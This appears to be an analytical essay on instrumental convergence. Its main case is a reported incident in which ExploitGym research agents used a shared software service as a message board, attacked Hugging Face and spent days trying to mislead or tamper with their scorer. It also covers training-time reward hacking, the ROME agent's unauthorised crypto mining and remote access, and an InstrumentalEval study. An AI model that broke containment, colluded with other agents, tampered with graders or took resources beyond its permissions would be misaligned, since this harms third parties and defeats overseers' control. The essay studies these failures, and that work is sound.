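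OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them offline and apart from one another. Some of their tasks were impossible because the named flaw gave no way to reach the hidden data. ExploitGym's makers put that share at 30–40%, and in its technical report on the incident, OpenAI counted 198 of 898 tasks that no model had ever solved. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for other ways to pass. Some found they could leave messages for one another in a service they all used to install software. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Between July 11 and 13 they gained access to parts of its production systems and copied four private code repositories.

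METR concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be understanding how the scoring worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to produce the hidden data for any task without using the flaw. But they had read the benchmark's published paper and believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject data obtained that way. So they spent days looking for ways to mislead or tamper with the scorer, and hoped to find clues in Hugging Face's systems. As METR understands it, OpenAI ran no such check, and agents that submitted the data would have passed.

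METR had an AI system read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label their reasons for joining. An agent could have several.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, its code, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
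| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping the other agents | 21 |

GPT-5.6 Sol produced these labels, and METR didn't have time to check them carefully. About 5% of the attackers also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest ran on an internal research model. When asked for one main motive per agent, GPT-5.6 Sol labeled about 60% as trying to understand the scorer and about 30% as looking for solutions or earlier attempts, though METR warns that the two are often hard to tell apart. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions, as Fortune (2026) did in July, before METR had investigated. METR doubts this explanation because many agents were already confident that their task had no solution. All of these interpretations rely on text the models wrote before acting, which may leave out what actually drove their choices.

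### Why a pass mark didn't limit the search

The two accounts disagree about what the agents hoped to find, but in both, the agents broke into another company's systems to pass a narrow task. As with the depot's objective of "at least one delivery", the score had a maximum, and there was no penalty for using more resources to reach it. An agent with an impossible task could not pass honestly, so a scheme for fooling the scorer was its best plan even if it gave the scheme only a 2% chance of working. Capping the score at a pass did not change which plan ranked highest.

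The agents also had different objectives, since each had its own program to attack, but the same knowledge would have helped nearly all of them because they expected the same kind of scorer to grade every task. This is instrumental convergence on a small scale. The theorems on power derive it from the number of outcomes a choice keeps open, whereas here it came from a single bottleneck that all the tasks shared. Internet access, other people's credentials and other agents' labour were also broadly useful, and the agents gathered all of them.

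A reader of Planned Obsolescence, a blog where one of the investigators wrote about the attack, offered the simplest version of this explanation. In the reader's account, the system was trying very hard to complete its task, and communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator became useful ways to do that.

Some of OpenAI's figures fit it well. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to take part in the board discussions and the attack if their task was harder or they had done more reasoning. The comparison is confounded, because an agent that solves its task stops, while one with an impossible task has more time to try other things. Still, it suggests agents that could pass honestly seldom tried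 anything else.

One agent's reasoning shows how the risk of spoiling its own result can restrain a planner even when the cap doesn't. The agent had prepared a scheme to interfere with the scoring program. Shortly before submitting, it estimated that the scheme would help in fewer than 5% of cases and might spoil its result in more than 20%. It deleted the scheme because of this estimate, not out of concern for the rules.

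Capping an agent's objective is therefore not enough. The designers would also have to make sure that the agent can reach the maximum by acceptable means, for instance by awarding full marks for a correct report that the task is impossible. This is easy to do for one task, but doing it for every task in a large collection requires knowing which ones are impossible, and ExploitGym's designers could only estimate how many there were.

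### Learned habits, unclear instructions and weak containment

Some of the agents' behavior doesn't fit the idea that each was trying to pass its own task. Many shared discoveries that did nothing for their own task, and some ran experiments for the group that were likely to ruin their own result. A few of these agents had little to lose, because they had already seen the hidden data and believed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway. One concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Others made such sacrifices while they still had large budgets left. METR also found that agents often had no clear idea of how the attack would help, only a broad hope of finding something interesting to share.

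Habits learned in training would explain this better. OpenAI reviewed the internal model's training and found that it had been rewarded for similar conduct. One agent had to recreate a software library by observing how the original responded to inputs. It found a way into where the original was stored, copied it, and earned the reward. Another had to save a post on a practice website with a particular update time. The site gave it no way to set the time, so it took control of the machine it was running on and changed the time there. Such probing became more frequent over one training run.

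OpenAI also trains its models to work with other agents through an official tool, and it believes that this habit spread to improvised channels. In May 2026, an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note asking any other agent to upload it. Other agents found such notes and began to answer them. An earlier message board of this kind was in use while the internal model was still in training.

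If habit is the better explanation, an agent may probe its surroundings even when it gains nothing, because similar steps were rewarded in training. Giving the agent a narrow task does not remove the habit. This would support Barnett and Gillen's point that developers have little control over the goals an AI acquires in training. But the habit has the same source as the incentive, since training kept the behavior that scored well, much as the search over Doom agents kept the ones that made fireballs vanish. MONA, which rewards a step only if an overseer approves of it, would probably have withheld the reward for copying the library. The figures on unsolved tasks suggest that incentives also mattered, because habit alone does not obviously explain why solved tasks are so rare on the board.

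Unclear instructions explain less of the behaviour in METR's sample, where agents often wrote that what they were doing was unintended. One noted, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." At least one refused to join because it recognised the activity as malicious. METR searched all the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none did. By contrast, agents in AM-Bench usually broke limits that nobody had told them about. The wording of the instructions may still have contributed, because it presented the limit as a condition for passing and the agents treated it as one more obstacle. Messages from other agents may also have worked as instructions, since a quarter of the agents in the table were carrying out an assignment.

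Weak containment made the attack possible. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about activity that staff traced to an ExploitGym run, and they decided not to stop it. By then, agents had taken over the software service, and their traffic brought it down on July 4. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests on July 7. Stronger barriers would have protected Hugging Face but would not have changed the agents' incentive to get out.

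### Mining that no task required

The agent ROME seems at first to show the same thing during training. A team backed by the Chinese technology company Alibaba trained it by reinforcement learning to write software and carry out other multi-step work. *Let It Flow* (2025), the team's report, describes an alarm from the training servers' firewall about traffic that suggested cryptocurrency mining and attempts to reach the internal network. The team first suspected a faulty setting or an intruder. When the alarms recurred, it compared their times with the training logs and found that they coincided with episodes in which the agent ran code, and that the agent had started the steps responsible. ROME had diverted graphics processors from training to mining and opened a remote-access connection to an outside machine. It had not been told to do these things, and its tasks did not require them.

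Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) connected the episode with instrumental convergence, and *Let It Flow* calls the events "instrumental side effects". Cryptocurrency is a resource, but the model had an instrumental incentive to acquire it only if it would have helped with the training tasks. The label fits poorly because the team doesn't explain how money would have helped the model pass the tests in those tasks. The model may instead have imitated something in its training text, or tried random actions that training had not yet discouraged.

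The matching times make it less likely that an employee was mining on the side, but the agent may still have been following instructions that an outsider planted in material it read. The team's account doesn't quote the agent's reasoning or give the number of episodes that involved mining. It still shows that a narrow task didn't keep an agent from taking resources, whatever the reason, and that the firewall detected the mining before the people watching the training did.

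### One model at sixteen stages of training

Unlike incidents, controlled tests can show whether training makes such conduct more common. In 2025, He and colleagues used a benchmark called InstrumentalEval to test whether language models trained by reinforcement learning pursue instrumental goals more often. It has 76 tasks in which a model might reason about, for instance, evading shutdown, copying itself, hiding unwanted behaviour or pretending to be aligned. A second model scores each response between 0 and 1 for how strongly it expresses such reasoning. The benchmark result is the share of responses that score at least 0.5.

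Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, ran this benchmark on OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small model whose developers released copies from many stages of its training. The developers trained it first to imitate example answers, then to favour answers marked as better, and finally, through reinforcement learning, to solve problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems.

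| Stage of training | Share of responses with instrumental reasoning |
|---|---|
| After imitating examples | 25.0% |
| After training on preferred answers | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 50 | 38.2% |
| Step 200 | 46.1% |
| Step 600 | 31.6% |
| Step 800 | 22.4% |
| Step 1,375 | 17.1% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

The share rose briefly and then fell to less than half its starting value. It should have kept rising if reinforcement learning in general pushed models towards instrumental goals. Most of the early rise also came before reinforcement learning began. The peak at step 200 is the highest of sixteen measurements, so it probably overstates the true rate a little, for the same reason that the best-scoring plan tends to turn out worse than its score.

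Each of the 76 tasks counts for 1.3 percentage points. Between the first stage and the last, 13 tasks stopped producing instrumental reasoning and 3 started. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 2% of the time. In a larger version of the model, with 32 billion parameters, the rate of instrumental reasoning also fell, from 35.5% at the first stage to 22.4% at the last, though Alparslan and colleagues call this result preliminary.

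The rates are less certain because they depend on the judge. Alparslan and colleagues had a different model score the same responses, and the two judges agreed on average in only 69% of cases, and in 55% at the peak. They agreed in 88% of cases on the final model, but a judge that never found instrumental reasoning would have agreed with the first judge exactly as often.

The benchmark also tests only what a model writes in reply to a prompt, in at most 1,024 tokens (fragments of words), with no tools and nothing to gain. This may explain much of the contrast with OpenAI's internal model. OLMo's training rewarded correct mathematics and never rewarded breaking out of anything, while OpenAI's training tasks gave agents working computers and sometimes did reward them for breaking out. Together, the two cases suggest that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on which shortcuts the training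 environment leaves open, but the models, measurements and training differ in too many ways to be sure.

### How often agents do this

The Hugging Face incident can't be used to estimate how often agents would attack in ordinary use. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the 1,200 on the message board were 6% of them and the 700 attackers were 3.5%. If it launched more, both shares were lower. Yet of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined the attack. Agents also recruited one another and copied what others had found, so for estimating a rate, the 700 attackers are closer to one event than to 700 independent ones.

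The conditions were also unusual. OpenAI had switched off safeguards to measure the models' maximum capabilities, gave some agents far more room to reason than its products allow, and had them try to break into software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". OpenAI's technical report calls the incident an outlier that arose from impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents.

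The closest thing to a figure for ordinary use comes from a later OpenAI test of how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the software and standing instructions that surround it in ChatGPT, which is good evidence that the setting matters a great deal. But the ratio doesn't show how often attempts still happen. A hundredfold drop could take the rate from one in two to one in 200, which would be alarming for a product that millions of people use, or from one in 10,000 to one in a million. The test also uses ExploitGym's tasks, and most people ask ChatGPT for other things. OpenAI built the test and chose the comparison, so an outside measurement would carry more weight.

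### What a verifier would have had to know

Nobody checked any agent's plan against a formal world model or safety specification, so the incident doesn't test guaranteed safe AI directly. The closest counterpart to either was OpenAI's belief that agents in its test environment could install software but could not reach the internet or one another. A formal model built on that belief would not have represented messages left in the software service. A verifier using that model could have proved that every request to the service was harmless, as the depot's verifier did for 20 trucks.

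Closing the gaps one at a time did not work. On July 5 and 6, OpenAI blocked the routes the agents had used and replaced the service with a fresh copy. By July 8, the agents had a new way to leave messages, and a different, previously unknown flaw in the same service gave them internet access. This is a real-world case of what Arbital calls the "nearest unblocked strategy" problem, with many agents searching in parallel.

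After the incident, OpenAI first denied its research agents all outbound network access and later removed the software service from their environment. This guards against flaws that nobody has found yet, much as a depot model does by rejecting every untested fleet. But some of OpenAI's research tasks need web pages or software packages, so somebody has to decide which connections to allow again.
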